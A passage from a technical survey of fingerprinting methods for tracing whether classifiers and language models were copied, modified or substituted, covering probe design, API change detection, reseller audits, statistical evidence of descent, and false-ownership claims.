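An AUC of 0.025 is still informative, since flagging low scores instead of high ones would give 0.975. But the owner does not know in advance how a stranger has modified the target, and the reversed rule would miss ordinary fine-tuned copies. It would probably also flag independently developed networks that were adversarially trained for security.

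The size of the effect is very uncertain. Yang and colleagues measured 0.742 for ADV-TRA under a modification of the same name, with the same dataset and target architecture. Xu and colleagues, who developed ADV-TRA, had found that even their worst adversarially trained copies matched the target much more often than independent models did. Neither of the later papers states the size of the alterations that the copies were trained to resist. Larger alterations would push the boundary further out, which could account for much of the difference.

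### The target's own mistakes as probes

Godinot and colleagues propose a simple baseline, the Anna Karenina heuristic, that uses natural images instead of altered ones. The owner collects images that the target misclassifies and checks whether the suspect gives them the same wrong labels. The heuristic relies on the fact that accurate classifiers give the same right answers but make different mistakes. Its name comes from Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

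An identical copy always matches. For any other model, Godinot and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often it differs from the target on these images:

share of the target's errors on which they differ ≥ (overall disagreement − suspect's error rate) / target's error rate.

Suppose the target and the suspect are each 90 per cent accurate and disagree on 15 per cent of inputs. Out of 1,000 inputs, each makes 100 errors and they disagree on 150. When they disagree and the target is right, the suspect must be wrong, which can happen at most 100 times. So at least 50 of the disagreements fall on the target's 100 errors. The formula gives the same fraction, (0.15 − 0.10)/0.10 = 0.5.

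For real networks, the guarantee is usually much weaker. The CIFAR-10 networks in the churn experiments had an error rate of 6.0 per cent and disagreed on 5.7 per cent of images, so the limit is below zero and guarantees nothing. The heuristic works because the networks disagreed much more often on each other's errors (54 per cent) than on images overall (5.7 per cent). The theorem does not predict this measured difference.

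Godinot and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several images and taking a majority vote. On ImageNet, a majority vote over 100 images would flag most independent models, because separately trained networks gave the same wrong label on about 55 per cent of each other's errors. The owner needs a threshold higher than a simple majority, set by testing independent models. Some shared errors may come from mislabelled images, where good classifiers would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

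The heuristic did about as well as much more complicated methods on two existing benchmarks. SACBench uses CIFAR-10, and ModelReuse has separate collections of dog and flower photographs. On the flowers, the heuristic beat all the existing methods tested. Most methods improved little beyond 50 to 100 queries.

In the CIFAR-10 tests by Yang and colleagues, misclassified images scored 0.848 on fine-tuned copies, above IPGuard's 0.741 but well below AnaFP's 0.979. Careful placement of probes may help, then, when fine-tuning is strong. It takes more computation, though, since finding the misclassified images took only 20 seconds and needed no surrogate models. Geng and colleagues also report scores for the misclassified-image heuristic, but these are not comparable because they describe it as making adversarial examples from those images.

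Combining the two approaches can also improve detection. When Godinot and colleagues started IPGuard's search from images that the target already misclassified, the detection rate on ModelReuse rose by 10 percentage points.

### Recording only right and wrong answers

Maho and colleagues, who also used natural images, took 35 public ImageNet networks and made variants by fine-tuning them, pruning them, lowering their numerical precision or altering the images before classification. They discarded variants that had lost more than 15 per cent of the original's accuracy, which left 1,081 models.

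For each image, their label-only test records whether a model gives the correct class, ignoring which wrong class it chooses. It then measures how much the target's pattern of right and wrong answers reveals about the suspect's. The distance between the models is

1 − I / min(H₁, H₂),

where H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two patterns and I is their mutual information, the amount that one pattern reveals about the other. Suppose the target is right on 50 of 100 images. If the suspect is right on 45 of those and on 5 of the others, the distance is about 0.47. If it is right on 25 of each, the target's pattern reveals nothing about the suspect's and the distance is 1.

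This explains a result that seems to contradict the Anna Karenina heuristic. Maho and colleagues recognised 0.1 per cent of the variants when they used only images that the target misclassified, because the target's pattern was then "wrong" every time and carried no information. They recognised about 91 per cent when the target classified 30 per cent of the images correctly and misclassified the other 70 per cent. Godinot and colleagues can use mistakes alone because they compare which wrong labels the models give.

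With 100 randomly chosen images, Maho and colleagues recognised 79.4 per cent of variants, compared with 66.9 per cent with their version of IPGuard. They recognised 95.2 per cent when they chose images on which many known models disagreed, but that requires a large collection of models.

The mixture of right and wrong answers was particularly useful when the service altered its inputs. After a reduction in the number of colours, the mixture recognised 95.4 per cent of variants and IPGuard 9.2 per cent. After JPEG compression, however, IPGuard recognised all the variants and the mixture 94.7 per cent. The mixture did worst against randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy versions of an image and returns the most common label, but it still recognised 79.1 per cent of those variants, compared with 26.1 per cent for IPGuard.

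Natural images have another practical advantage, because a service that screens for adversarial examples should not reject them. But both methods need a classifier that makes mistakes, and Maho and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cannot handle almost perfect ones. The owner of an almost perfect classifier would still need crafted probes.

### Benchmarks that are too easy

Godinot and colleagues also used their simple baseline to examine the benchmarks, and found that existing methods had largely solved the recognition of identical, quantised and fine-tuned copies. Even 100 randomly chosen ordinary images were enough to identify every fine-tuned copy in SACBench, so IPGuard's perfect result on those copies gives little support to the original experiment. The result with ordinary images also suggests that the fine-tuning in SACBench was mild, since such images can reveal a copy only if it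 has kept nearly all of the target's labels.

A second weakness of SACBench is that its copies and unrelated models differ clearly in how often they share the target's mistakes, while in ModelReuse the two groups overlap. SAC, the method its creators introduced with it, also uses misclassified images, so the benchmark happens to favour that kind of evidence. Godinot and colleagues suspect that SACBench's models are not varied enough.

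Networks trained on the target's outputs remained hard to recognise. For networks trained on the target's probabilities, the recognition rate was 64 per cent with IPGuard, 78 per cent with the misclassified images and 81 per cent with SAC. For those trained only on its labels, the rates fell to 12, 46 and 59 per cent. A benchmark that combines these networks with quantised and fine-tuned copies in a single score can make a method look reliable even if it misses most of the networks trained only on labels.

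## Observation of deployed models: inputs that reveal any change

A company that uploads its classifier to a cloud service may later want to check that the service still runs exactly that model. The provider might have replaced it with a compressed version to save money, or an attacker might have altered its weights. The company can use probes again, but now it wants probes whose labels change after the slightest modification to the model.

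These probes also lie near the decision boundary, but they should have almost no margin, whereas IPGuard gives its probes enough margin for their labels to survive fine-tuning. The table shows how each kind of probe should behave if it works well.

| Suspect model | Probe for detecting change | Probe for tracing descent |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified target | Same label | Same label |
| Fine-tuned or quantised copy | Often a different label | Same label |
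| Independent model | Usually a different label | Usually a different label |

A lightly fine-tuned copy and an unrelated network can therefore both set off a change detector. A changed label suggests that the served model is not the original, but it is not evidence for or against the model being derived from the original.

### Probes with almost no margin

In 2019, He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, searched for images on which a network's outputs respond strongly to small weight changes. They measured the response by

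S = ‖∂f/∂W‖²,

the sum of the squared rates at which each output changes with each weight. Starting from an ordinary image, their method adjusts the pixels to raise S while keeping the picture close to the original.

Testing a model with a single image can miss a modification. If a neuron outputs zero for that image, changing the weights that lead out of it doesn't affect the model's output. For this reason, He and colleagues chose sets of images that together activate as many neurons as possible. With fewer than ten images, and only the top label for each, they detected more than 99.95 per cent of the attacks they tried, including compression.

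But even a large change in the scores need not change the label if the margin is wide. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, instead look for images on which several classes nearly tie. Their method, IBSF, picks K classes, usually the ones the target ranks highest for the starting image, and adjusts the pixels to maximise

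−Σ yᵢ log yᵢ,

where yᵢ is the probability of class i and the sum covers only the K chosen classes. The result is highest when their probabilities are equal. IrisFP also uses near-ties between many classes, but it gives one class a lead so that the label survives.

Bai and colleagues argue that sensitivity grows with K. They define sensitivity as the cross-entropy between the old and new probabilities and assume that modifications change each probability by zero on average. The expected sensitivity is then the entropy of the original probabilities, which is log K for a K-way tie. This argument is weak because that entropy depends only on how evenly the target model spreads its probability. It doesn't measure how much a modification changes the output, and it would be the same if nobody had modified the model.

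If K classes are almost exactly tied on an input and a modification shifts their logits at random, each class is equally likely to have the highest logit afterwards. The original label then survives with probability 1/K, so a single probe detects the change 50 per cent of the time with two tied classes and 90 per cent with ten.

In one CIFAR-10 test, Bai and colleagues mislabelled one training image and fine-tuned only the last layer. A single probe detected the change 35.7 per cent of the time with two classes and 65.2 per cent with ten. Both rates are below the simple prediction, perhaps because such slight fine-tuning did not always overcome even the small remaining margins. Together, five ten-class probes detected every modified CIFAR-10 network in the experiment.

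An attacker who obtains some of the probes can train the modified model to keep those probes' labels. When Bai and colleagues tried this with 1,000 leaked probes, detection fell to zero on those probes but fell by only about 10 per cent on fresh ones. The owner should therefore keep some probes unused.

*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by placing probes near "steep" boundaries, where the outputs are also highly sensitive to weight changes. It also spreads the probes over different parts of the boundary, because a modification that misses one part may still affect another. The table shows how often a single probe detected a modified ImageNet network. The fine-tuning changed only the last layer, at a learning rate of only 0.00001.

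| Method | Last layer fine-tuned | Quantised | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive samples | 35.4% | 81.2% | 72.2% |
| IBSF, 2 classes | 56.3% | 90.4% | 85.5% |
| IBSF, 10 classes | 88.7% | 91.3% | 93.3% |
| SDBF, 2 classes | 62.1% | 90.5% | 89.4% |
| SDBF, 10 classes | 91.4% | 94.7% | 95.4% |

The number of tied classes matters more than steepness. For last-layer fine-tuning, going from two classes to ten adds about 30 percentage points, while switching from IBSF to SDBF adds 3 to 6. The ten-class rates are close to the 90 per cent expected from the simple argument. With two classes, the rates for quantisation and pruning are well above the expected 50 per cent, probably because ImageNet has many other classes that can overtake the two tied ones.

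### Why an unchanged model can raise an alarm

He et al. guarantee zero false positives, and IBSF flags a model as soon as one label differs. Both assume that an unmodified model always gives the same label to the same input. Serving noise is most likely to break that assumption when an input's top two labels nearly tie. If each of five probes independently had the 30.6 per cent chance of flipping that Kasa et al. measured for the narrowest margins in 16-bit text classifiers, the test would flag an unmodified model about 84 per cent of the time.

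An image classifier that runs at 32-bit precision on fixed hardware should do much better, but the owner of a model in the cloud may not control the precision or the hardware. The owner could send every probe several times soon after deployment and discard those whose labels vary. That would reduce false alarms but also remove the most sensitive probes.

### Border inputs

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) keep exactly the inputs that such a filter would remove. They study language models and treat the first token of the answer as the label. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie for the highest logit.

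A language model normally samples each token with probabilities that depend on the logits divided by a temperature. Suppose two tokens have equal logits, and a small modification makes the first token's logit 0.01 higher than the second's. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises from 50 to about 50.25 per cent, and a user would need well over 100,000 samples to notice the change. But at a temperature of 0.001, it rises to almost 100 per cent, and a few samples are enough.

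Chauvin and colleagues derive how much each sample reveals about a small weight change. With two leading tokens, their formula reduces to

p(1 − p) × (g/T)²,

where p is the first token's probability, T is the temperature, and g is the rate at which the gap between the two logits changes as the weights move. In an exact tie, p is 0.5 at every temperature, so lowering T from 1 to 0.1 makes each sample 100 times as informative. If one token leads by 1, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, and the same reduction in temperature makes each sample about 40 times less informative.

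Chauvin and colleagues attribute the many ties they found to rounding and to small differences between runs of the same model. Such serving noise helps expose border inputs, because it makes the model return different tokens for the same prompt even at a temperature of zero.

The user sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer as border inputs. This search does not require access to the model's weights or probabilities. If two tokens are equally likely, three attempts reveal the tie 75 per cent of the time. The user then sends each border input another 50 times to record how often each token appears.

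This record shows how much the tokens normally vary, so that only a change in their pattern counts. In the simplest version of the test, the user reports a change if a token appears in the old samples but not in the new ones, or the reverse. With only three new samples, this rule gives too many false alarms, because an unchanged 50–50 tie produces the same token three times in a row 25 per cent of the time. Ten new samples would reduce that to 0.2 per cent.

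To save queries, Chauvin and colleagues take only three new samples for each of five prompts, then average the total variation between old and new samples across the prompts. Averaging means that one prompt that happens to give the same token three times has little effect. If the model is unchanged, each prompt is tied between two equally likely tokens, and the samples are independent, all five prompts will each give a single token three times only about 0.1 per cent of the time.

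They tested the method on nine open models that they had changed to varying degrees by fine-tuning, pruning or adding random noise. The AUC, here the chance that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, averaged 0.90. It was still 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning on one example. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing method that uses only output text would cost $67 a year to reach an AUC of 0.88.

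### Three weeks of monitoring commercial services

Chauvin and colleagues also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider. These covered 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one border input on 102 endpoints, or 78 per cent. They excluded expensive endpoints, so the share could differ for the most expensive models. The search could not work on two endpoints because the provider hid the reasoning that precedes the answer, including the first token.

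For continuous monitoring, they took an earlier set of 93 endpoints and followed the 53 on which they had found border inputs. They sampled each one every 24 hours for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A change counted as lasting if the average total variation stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for an equal period. This rule prevents false alarms from brief faults or unlucky samples, but it also misses real changes that last only a day or two. At the endpoints' prices, hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

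Public records confirm the cause of only one of the eight changes. Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, announced in its changelog that on 29 January it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two other changes affected the same DeepSeek model at different providers. Chauvin and colleagues suspect a similar replacement, because Together AI had recently redirected requests for that model too.

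The border inputs could not have identified the cause without the changelog. A tie can break because the provider quantised the model, fine-tuned it, changed its hidden instructions or moved it to other hardware. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes substitution, where a provider swaps one model for another, from drift, where the configuration changes but the provider still considers it the same model. Border inputs can give the same result for both.

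Border inputs are also poor evidence that two models are related. When two endpoints served the same model, a prompt that was a border input on one had 2.4 times the odds of being a border input on the other, compared with other prompts. When the endpoints served different models, the odds were 1.07 times as high. The link is weak even between nominally identical models, and fine-tuning would probably weaken it further.

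*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out that users may also have to search for new border inputs after each change, because the old ones may no longer produce ties. It instead uses one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint and compares embeddings of the responses, lists of numbers that represent their meaning.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

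Many people use language models through resellers, which might advertise an expensive model but serve a cheaper one. Border inputs could raise an alarm when this happens, but also when a reseller serves the advertised model on different hardware or with added instructions. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore look for answers that stay the same despite such ordinary differences but change when another model replaces the advertised one.

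The probes are questions that one model keeps answering the same way, right or wrong, while other models often disagree. They fall between common facts, on which most models agree, and very obscure questions, which a single model may answer differently each time. For example, one question is about the boiling point of the chemical hexamethyldisilazane. The stored answer for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is 126 °C, and any answer within 3 °C counts as a match.

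In a test with four models, each matched its own stored answers on 84 to 93 per cent of such questions, while the other models matched them on 44 to 79 per cent. On common facts, other models matched the stored answers 78 to 96 per cent of the time. On very obscure questions, the models matched their own earlier answers only 39 to 45 per cent of the time.

Fang and colleagues calibrate the test by asking the official model every question again and counting how often its answers differ from the stored ones. They then calculate a 99 per cent upper confidence limit on that rate. They flag a reseller only if, at that limit, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of getting as many mismatches as the reseller did. For GPT-4.1-nano, 7.3 per cent of 109 answers differed, which gave a limit of 15.3 per cent. The test would therefore flag a reseller at about 24 mismatches.

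The test detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement came from the same or a lower price tier. It raised no false alarms when Fang and colleagues retested the 16 official models, or in 28 further retests with new questions in September 2026. Even with no errors in 44 retests, the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7 per cent. The calculation also treats the answers as independent, although the auditor sends questions in groups of ten and one fault could affect a whole group.

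Fang and colleagues then varied the instructions, temperature and supporting documents given to five models. Their test raised no false alarms in 30 trials, while MET, which compares the full distributions of two models' responses, raised 29. Their test also flagged none of nine quantised services. But when they compared the answers question by question with a more sensitive test, they could distinguish four of the nine from the official versions. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance whether quantisation should count as a change.

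The test is less reliable when the replacement is more capable than the advertised model, because a stronger model also knows many of the facts at the edge of the weaker one's knowledge. The test missed 13 of 85 such replacements. GPT-4.1-nano's questions did not distinguish it from 10 of the 11 models in higher price tiers, including models from other companies. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that two models are the same or even related.

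The stored answers also go out of date when the official model changes. All 16 models still passed after seven weeks, but after 179 days the share of GLM-5's answers that differed from the stored ones had risen from 4.2 to 16.5 per cent. An auditor who relied on the old answers could accuse an honest reseller, so the official model needs retesting shortly before each audit.

A reseller can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the test had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a budget substitute once the substitute handled between 15 and 34 per cent of requests, depending on the models. Substitutes of a similar class had to handle 22 to 55 per cent of requests for the same chance of detection. These simulations assume that the reseller chooses requests at random. A reseller that recognised the audit questions could evade the test by sending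 them all to the genuine model.

Fang and colleagues audited 28 endpoints from six real resellers and flagged seven, six of which advertised Claude models. On one, 47.9 per cent of the answers attributed to Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the stored ones, compared with 4.3 per cent for the official model. Ordinary serving noise is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but the test does not identify what the reseller was running. A large mismatch can also occur when the weights are unchanged. When Fang and colleagues told Kimi-K2 to give approximate answers, its mismatch rate rose to 20 per cent and the test wrongly flagged it.

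## What a count of matching labels proves about origin

In the IPGuard experiment on CIFAR-10, the most heavily pruned copy gave the target's label on 71 of 100 probes, and none of the 80 independent models matched on more than 9. Suppose an owner also gets 71 matches from a suspect model of unknown origin. If each probe were a separate trial and an independent model had a 9 per cent chance of matching on each, the binomial probability of 71 or more matches would be about 5 × 10⁻⁵¹. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* describes a fingerprint match as a probabilistic claim, not a cryptographic one, but the difference would hardly matter at a probability this low.

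The calculation is wrong because a single network labels all 100 probes. If that network happens to have a boundary like the target's, it will match the target's labels on many probes at once.

### Why the binomial formula overstates the case

Suppose 99 in 100 independent networks match 3 per cent of the probes, and the other one resembles the target by chance and matches 75 per cent. About 85 per cent of these unusual networks would reach 71 matches, so a randomly chosen independent network has about a 0.85 per cent chance, or 1 in 120, of doing so. Applying the binomial formula to the average matching rate of 3.7 per cent would wrongly suggest that 71 matches is practically impossible.

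Even with 10,000 probes, the owner would know this suspect's matching rate to within about a percentage point, but not how often independent networks have such a rate. To learn that, the owner would have to test more independent networks. Some independent networks do have unusually high rates. When Cao and colleagues made probes with a single gradient step, one network trained from scratch matched 78 per cent of them.

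The binomial formula does work for a watermark whose labels the owner drew at random, since each label is then a separate draw.

### What the control models establish

Call the share of independent models that a test would flag its false-accusation rate, p. If the owner tests n randomly chosen independent models, the chance that none is flagged is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate:

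p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent models tested, none flagged | Upper bound on the false-accusation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The CIFAR-10 experiment had 80 such models and the ImageNet experiment had ten. Ten is so few that a test that wrongly flags a quarter of innocent developers' models could still get a perfect result on ImageNet.

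Ranking the models gives a second figure. If the suspect were independent and comparable to the 80 controls, each of the 81 models would be equally likely to have the highest matching rate, so the suspect would rank first with probability 1/81, or 1.2 per cent. This figure ignores the gap between the highest control, at 9 per cent, and the suspect, at 71 per cent. The gap must be further evidence against independence, but quantifying it requires an assumption about how matching rates are distributed above 9 per cent, where the experiment has no data from controls.

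Both calculations also assume that the controls are a random sample of the models that might be suspected but were not derived from the target. Fifty of the 80 controls had the target's architecture, and another 20 were poor classifiers. Without the poor classifiers, the bound rises to 4.9 per cent. A real competitor might use different data, a newer architecture or a public starting point, and the bound does not cover these cases.

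Repeated tests on the same few models provide less evidence than tests on separate models. Shao and colleagues report no false alarms for their method, FIT-Print, in 144 tests on independent models. If these were 144 separate models, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be 2.1 per cent. But the tests used 48 models derived from four source networks, each compared with the three sources it did not come from. There are only 12 pairings of one source with another, and even if we treat those as independent, the bound is 22 per cent. IPGuard flagged 30.6 per cent of the same 144 cases, far above the 3.7 per cent bound from its original experiment, so a bound measured on one set of controls can be far too low for another.

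### Many suspects, few copies

Godinot and colleagues compare methods at a threshold that flags 5 per cent of unrelated models. That is reasonable for research, but an owner who screened 1,000 independent services at this threshold would wrongly accuse about 50 of them. Even at a false-accusation rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one false accusation would be 63 per cent. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent requires a rate of about 0.005 per cent. To confirm that rate, the owner would need to test roughly 60,000 independent models without a false match.

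The probability that a flagged model is a copy also depends on how common copies are among the suspects. Suppose 10 of 1,000 suspects are copies, the test detects all 10, and its false-accusation rate is 3.7 per cent. The test also flags about 37 of the 990 independent models, so only 10 of the roughly 47 flagged models are copies. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Share of copies among suspects | Chance that a flagged model is a copy, at 3.7% false accusations | At 0.1% |
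|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 21% | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 96% | 99.9% |

The 3.7 per cent is an upper bound, so the evidence may be stronger than the middle column suggests. Still, 71 matches from a company that hired the engineer who had access to the weights are much stronger evidence than 71 matches from one of a thousand services picked from a list. I would treat the second result only as a reason to investigate.

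### Descent as a hypothesis test

The next-token comparison by Nikolić and colleagues is a hypothesis test. For each unrelated control model, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with its supposed parent no more often than with that control. They compare the two agreement rates using a z-test for a difference between proportions and correct for the number of controls. They report descent only if the suspect agrees with the parent significantly more often than with each control.

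The z-test treats the prompts as random and the models as fixed, so it has the same weakness as the binomial formula. Suppose the suspect agrees with the parent on 30 per cent of prompts and with the closest control on 27 per cent. With 1,000 prompts the p-value is about 0.07, which is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With 3,000 prompts it is about 0.005. The extra prompts show that the three-point difference is real, but that difference could still come from similar training data.

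When Nikolić and colleagues raised the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 on their larger benchmark, which had 383 derived models, the share of derived models they recognised rose from 56 to 77 per cent. Precision, the share of reported parents that were correct, fell from 95 to 92 per cent. They explain that a few prompts reveal only strong similarities, most of which come from descent, while more prompts also reveal weaker ones that don't come from descent.

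The choice of controls had a much larger effect. With four randomly chosen controls instead of all 57, precision on that benchmark fell below 10 per cent. The benchmark included medical and coding models, and a coding model will agree with another coding model more than with four general ones. On a smaller benchmark of general-purpose models, precision with four controls was 55 per cent. Precision was close to 100 per cent when the tester named one candidate parent in advance instead of searching for the closest model. The figures also depend on the share of models that are derived, which was 72 per cent in the larger benchmark.

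Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the random starting weights as the source of chance. If those same weights had been assigned with a hidden layer's neurons in a different order, training would have produced the same network with those neurons reordered. So if two models are independent, the actual order of neurons in one should match the other no more closely than a shuffled order does. With 999 shuffles, an independent model's actual order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching more closely than every shuffled order, whatever data either developer used.

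This test gives an exact false-alarm rate without control models. It identified all 69 related pairs among 21 language models with the Llama 2 architecture. But it needs both models' weights, and a thief can defeat it by shuffling the neurons. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test that realigns the neurons first. This version doesn't guarantee an exact false-alarm rate, though its output behaved like a p-value on 141 pairs of independent models. An owner who sees only labels has no equivalent calculation.

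### Two models from one public base

When different developers fine-tune classifiers from the same public network, one classifier can be wrongly flagged as derived from another. Even the weight test would correctly show that the two are not independent, and an owner could easily mistake that result for proof of theft.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues compared siblings directly in *Model Lineage Closeness Analysis* (2025). Their method starts from ordinary training images instead of probes near the boundary. It moves each image in the direction that changes the source model's label, and records how far the image has to move before the source changes its label and how far before the suspect does. An image counts as a match if both models give the same label before the change and the same label after it. The score is

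(1 − average difference in distance) × (share of images that match).

If the labels match on 60 of 100 images and the distances differ by 0.1 on average, the score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Tang, Zhang and colleagues treat two models as related if the score is above 0.35, a threshold they set using separate models. Before testing, they discard images that even lightly modified copies of the original model label differently, and images that unrelated models label the same way.

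The method was right about 193 of 198 pairs, or 97 per cent, and flagged none of the 72 unrelated pairs. Flagging every pair would have been right about 64 per cent. ModelDiff, which compares distances between outputs, recognised every derived model but flagged 51 of the 72 unrelated pairs.

In a further experiment, Tang, Zhang and colleagues made seven modified versions of each of two source models and compared all 14 with one another. Sibling pairs scored lower than parent-child pairs, but clearly higher than pairs from different sources. A threshold that separates children from unrelated models could therefore misclassify siblings as children. The main experiment did not measure how often this happens, because the benchmark's 26 retrained controls were all trained from scratch.

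The way the method handles models with different tasks makes this harder. If the source sorts flowers and the suspect sorts dogs, Tang, Zhang and colleagues first retrain the source on the suspect's training data, then compare the two dog classifiers. They recognised all 14 transferred models this way. But if the suspect does come from the source, the retrained source is its sibling, so this version of the test has to accept siblings. An owner who used it could not rule out that the source and the suspect both came from a shared public base. The owner would also need the suspect's training data, or similar data.

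The owner can make the best controls here by fine-tuning the public network several times on the same task, with different seeds and data, and running the probes on these siblings. If the siblings match the target on 55 to 65 of 100 probes, the shared public base is enough to explain a suspect's 60 matches. If no sibling matches on more than 20, the base does not explain the suspect's 60. The owner can also discard the probes that siblings match and keep those that depend on the target's own fine-tuning. The labels on those probes may be less stable, so the owner should also check them on modified copies of the target.

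The public base model is a useful control when it performs the same task as the owner's model, as base language models do. A suspect made directly from the base should usually agree with the base more than with the owner's model, while a copy of the owner's model should agree more with the owner's model. Heavy fine-tuning could make the difference harder to detect.

### Shared data and shared mistakes

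Models can also agree because they learned from the same examples. If a public dataset labels a photograph of a wolf as a dog, two networks trained on it may both repeat the error. This matters most for tests that use the target's mistakes, because separately trained networks already share many of them.

Evidence from language models suggests that training itself makes models resemble each other. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), Tang, Wu and colleagues compared the internal representations of seven models, none derived from another, on a scale where 1 means the same structure. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, while most pairs with the same architectures but random weights scored between 0.31 and 0.54. One base model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 0.685 with the supposedly unrelated Qwen2.5-7B and 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version. The same company made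 both Qwen families, and they may well share training data. These results show how an unrelated model can look closer than a real relative, but they measure internal representations rather than labels, so the scores can't be converted into rates of matching labels.

Dataset inference carries the same risk. It looks for signs of the owner's training data by checking whether the suspect model places those images at different distances from its decision boundary than other images. In CIFAR-10 tests by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, 2023), the highest-scoring independent model reached 90.0 out of 100, while the lowest-scoring copy reached 72.8.

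To test whether matches come from shared data or shared weights, the owner can train control models from new random weights on the data that the suspect's developer probably used, including its label errors. If these controls match as often as the suspect does, the matches are not evidence of copied weights. If the data are private, the matches might still be evidence that the data were stolen, which is a separate accusation. People can also recheck the labels of natural probes and remove the mislabelled ones.

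### Distilled models

Distillation produces intermediate match counts that are hard to interpret. A suspect with 30 matches might be a student of the target, a heavily modified copy of its weights, or an unusual independent model. A low count does not show that the suspect is independent either, because many methods had AUCs near 0.5 for distilled models. The method of Tang, Zhang and colleagues made five errors, all on the 14 distilled models they tested, even though those models had the teacher's architecture and learned from its internal values as well as its outputs. IPGuard missed all 14 distilled models.

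The owner can train some students from the target and others from unrelated teachers, then compare their matching rates with the suspect's. The second group shows how much of the match comes from distillation in general. If the weights of the target and the suspect become available, the first test by Zhu and colleagues can help, because they count a student with its own random starting weights as independent. A strong label match without a weight match would then fit distillation better than direct copying, provided nobody had shuffled the neurons. Query logs can also help, since distilling a model through its public service requires sending it many inputs.

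### Which model came first

If classifiers A and B give the same label to 71 of 100 probes, that count does not show whether B was derived from A, A from B, or both from a third model, C. Making the probes from A does not remove the ambiguity, because A would have inherited B's decision boundary if it was derived from B.

The weights sometimes show which model was derived from the other. If B's weights are exactly A's weights rounded to 8 bits, B almost certainly came from A, because rounding destroys information that nobody could recover to make A from B. Fine-tuning leaves no such obvious trace. When the weights don't show which model came first, the owner needs dated evidence, such as saved checkpoints, training logs or release records.

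Liu and colleagues build dates into their procedure. The accuser publishes a commitment, which is a short code that fixes the contents of the model and probes without revealing them. A trusted service timestamps it, and a judge then checks that the accuser's timestamp is earlier than the suspect's, if the suspect has one. The timestamps show who registered first, which may not be who trained first, because a thief could register a stolen model before its owner does. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp. Detailed training records are not conclusive either, since Liu and colleagues cite work in which other researchers forged such records for less than the cost of training.

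In two well-known disputes, the people involved confirmed where the model came from. In 2024, the developers of Llama3-V released a model derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper credit, then admitted it and withdrew the model, according to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*. In January of that year, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu. The head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a business partner. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed from the weights that Miqu derives from Llama 2, but the weights could not have shown who leaked the model or whether Mistral had a right to it.

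### Probes chosen to accuse

Everything so far assumes an honest owner, but a dishonest one can search for probes to which many networks will give the same wrong label. Liu and colleagues trained their own network, then altered images until it and several independent networks misclassified them. They changed each colour value by at most 16. Making 100 probes took about 14 minutes on CIFAR-10, excluding the time to train the networks.

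They then accused networks with different architecture and training data. The table shows the results for the fingerprinting method of Lukas and colleagues. The ordinary threshold is the average of the matching rates of independent models and copies on honest probes, and the strict threshold is the lowest matching rate for any copy.

| Images | Ordinary threshold | Strict threshold | Innocent suspect |
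|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.5% | 87% | 94.3% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 30% | 46% | 72.6% |
| Faces, with Amazon's Rekognition service as the suspect | 28.5% | 36% | 68.4% |

The accusation succeeded every time. A timestamp would not prevent it, because the accuser can make the probes before the suspect exists. On CIFAR-10, a source network with only 75 per cent accuracy was enough to exceed the usual threshold against a suspect with 86 per cent accuracy. Liu and colleagues argue that the same attack works on IPGuard, but they did not test this.

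The 9 per cent false match rate therefore applies only to the honest probes on which Cao and colleagues measured it. A judge can catch the attack by training new independent models and testing the accuser's probes on them, because dishonest probes will match those models too. This check fails without a timestamp, because an accuser who can query the suspect model can tailor probes to match only that model. Liu and colleagues also warn that an accuser could use repeated claims to learn how to avoid matching the judge's models, so the judge should limit claims or charge for them.

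FIT-Print tries to make false claims harder by having the owner register a target pattern of 256 bits, such as a small logo. The owner alters images until measurements of the model's outputs reproduce the pattern. Shao and colleagues accept a match with up to 31.6 per cent of the bits wrong, and calculate a false-alarm probability of at most one in a billion. The calculation is again binomial and assumes random test images, but the owner has optimised them. Better evidence that false claims are hard comes from an experiment in which adding independent models to the optimisation barely made the pattern easier to transfer.

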